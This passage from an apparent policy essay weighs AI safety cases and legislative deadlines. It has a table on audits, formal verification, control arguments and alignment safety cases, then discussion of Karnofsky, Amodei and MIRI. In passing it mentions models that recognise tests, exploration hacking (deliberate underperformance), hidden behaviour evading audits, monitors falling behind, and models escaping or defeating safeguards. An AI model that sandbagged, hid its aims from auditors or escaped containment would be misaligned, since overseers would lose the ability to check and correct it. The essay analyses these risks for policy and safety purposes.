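| Audits of internals | Auditors found none of the flaws their tools usually catch | Blind trials on natural flaws; a measure of what the tools miss | A dishonest trainer may be able to hide behaviour from any efficient search | Likely: a published miss rate for planted flaws, which mostly takes labour | Possible: a miss rate for common natural flaws, as known cases accumulate | Unlikely: strong evidence that a model has no catastrophic aim, for lack of cases to test on |
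| Formal verification | Ordinary software and very small networks have stated properties | Proofs about working sandboxes; a definition of serious harm | No permanent certificate for systems that rewrite themselves | Possible: proofs about key parts of a sandbox, because engineers can state the property | Likely: proofs for much of the containment software, because AI can write them | Unlikely: a proof about a frontier model in general use, because nobody can specify the harm |
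| Control arguments | A closely watched internal model will probably not cause certain harms for some months | Stronger test opponents; continuous checks; outside access | None known, but monitors must keep up with models | Likely: an independently checked case for limited internal use | Possible: the same for later models, if monitorability stops falling | Unlikely: a case for the strongest models, if no test opponent can match them |
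| Alignment safety cases | Tests and observation have revealed no dangerous aim | A guard against exploration hacking; debate that works on research questions | None proved, but the guard has no known method | Unlikely: a numerical bound on misalignment, because models may recognise the tests | Possible: a case for honest answers in a closed setting, if new tools appear | Unlikely: a case for settings where one mistake is catastrophic, because only early ideas exist |

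Over the next year, a deadline would do the most for control arguments. Their remaining steps are mostly security and testing, companies have shown they can move staff to such work quickly, and outsiders can see whether a safeguard holds. A deadline would also help auditors measure how often they miss planted flaws. It would not work for exploration hacking, which fails the first condition because nobody can yet name the steps that lead to a reliable guard against it.

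The odds get worse when a case needs several steps. If each of the three steps left for control has an 80 per cent chance of being finished in three years, and the chances are independent, there is only about a one in two chance that all three will be finished, even though each step alone would comfortably pass the D.C. Circuit's test. A legislature that wanted better odds could set a separate date for each step, so that it had time to change the later requirements if an early step failed.

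A distant deadline also applies to models that nobody has seen. A catalytic converter that worked on a 1972 car probably needed only modest changes to work on a 1975 car, but under a three-year deadline for control, developers would have to keep their safeguards ahead of several generations of models whose abilities they can't yet test.

### Disagreement about the time needed

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2024 that mature risk management for AI could take decades. The history of other technologies makes this plausible. Catalytic converters reached most new cars eighteen years after the car industry's favourable research findings, and the legal deadline covered only the last five of those years. Discussion of safety cases for frontier AI is much younger, and Feakins and colleagues still described it as "nascent" in March 2026.

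However, a single claim can be defensible before the field is mature. An independently checked case that one internal model will not escape over the next few months doesn't require the habits and institutions that nuclear engineers built over decades. Karnofsky's estimate counts more heavily against a law that requires assurance to a strict numerical standard for public release, because regulators would need the reliable measurements and failure records that a mature field accumulates.

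Amodei is more hopeful, writing that he believes people can build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. thezvi objects that the essay doesn't explain why Amodei believes people can build AI safely, or how Anthropic would find out if it were wrong. This matters for timing, because Amodei's policy of slowing down while safety catches up works only if safety can catch up at a pace he would accept. Published results are still well short of his 2027 target for interpretability.

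He does have a point about the value of small delays. The Business Times quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is enough to repair a sandbox and rerun many tests, but probably too short for even one of the successive experiments that a new alignment method would need. A company that delays alone also risks losing its lead before it has learned much, which is a reason to apply the same rule to all the companies.

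The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long worked on the theory of AI alignment, thinks that no route will be ready in time. Researchers still have no method for exploration hacking or catastrophic aims, which is consistent with this view. The evidence on containment supports it less, because companies have made large improvements within weeks. Those improvements would not be enough if models will soon be able to defeat any safeguard that people can build and test. The institute and the more hopeful developers disagree mainly about whether that will happen.

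Some legislators want to act before this disagreement is settled. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. If the institute is right, a strict assurance deadline would eventually have a similar effect, because no developer could meet it. But that effect would begin only at the deadline, and until then developers could keep building more capable models unless the law also restricted what they could train.
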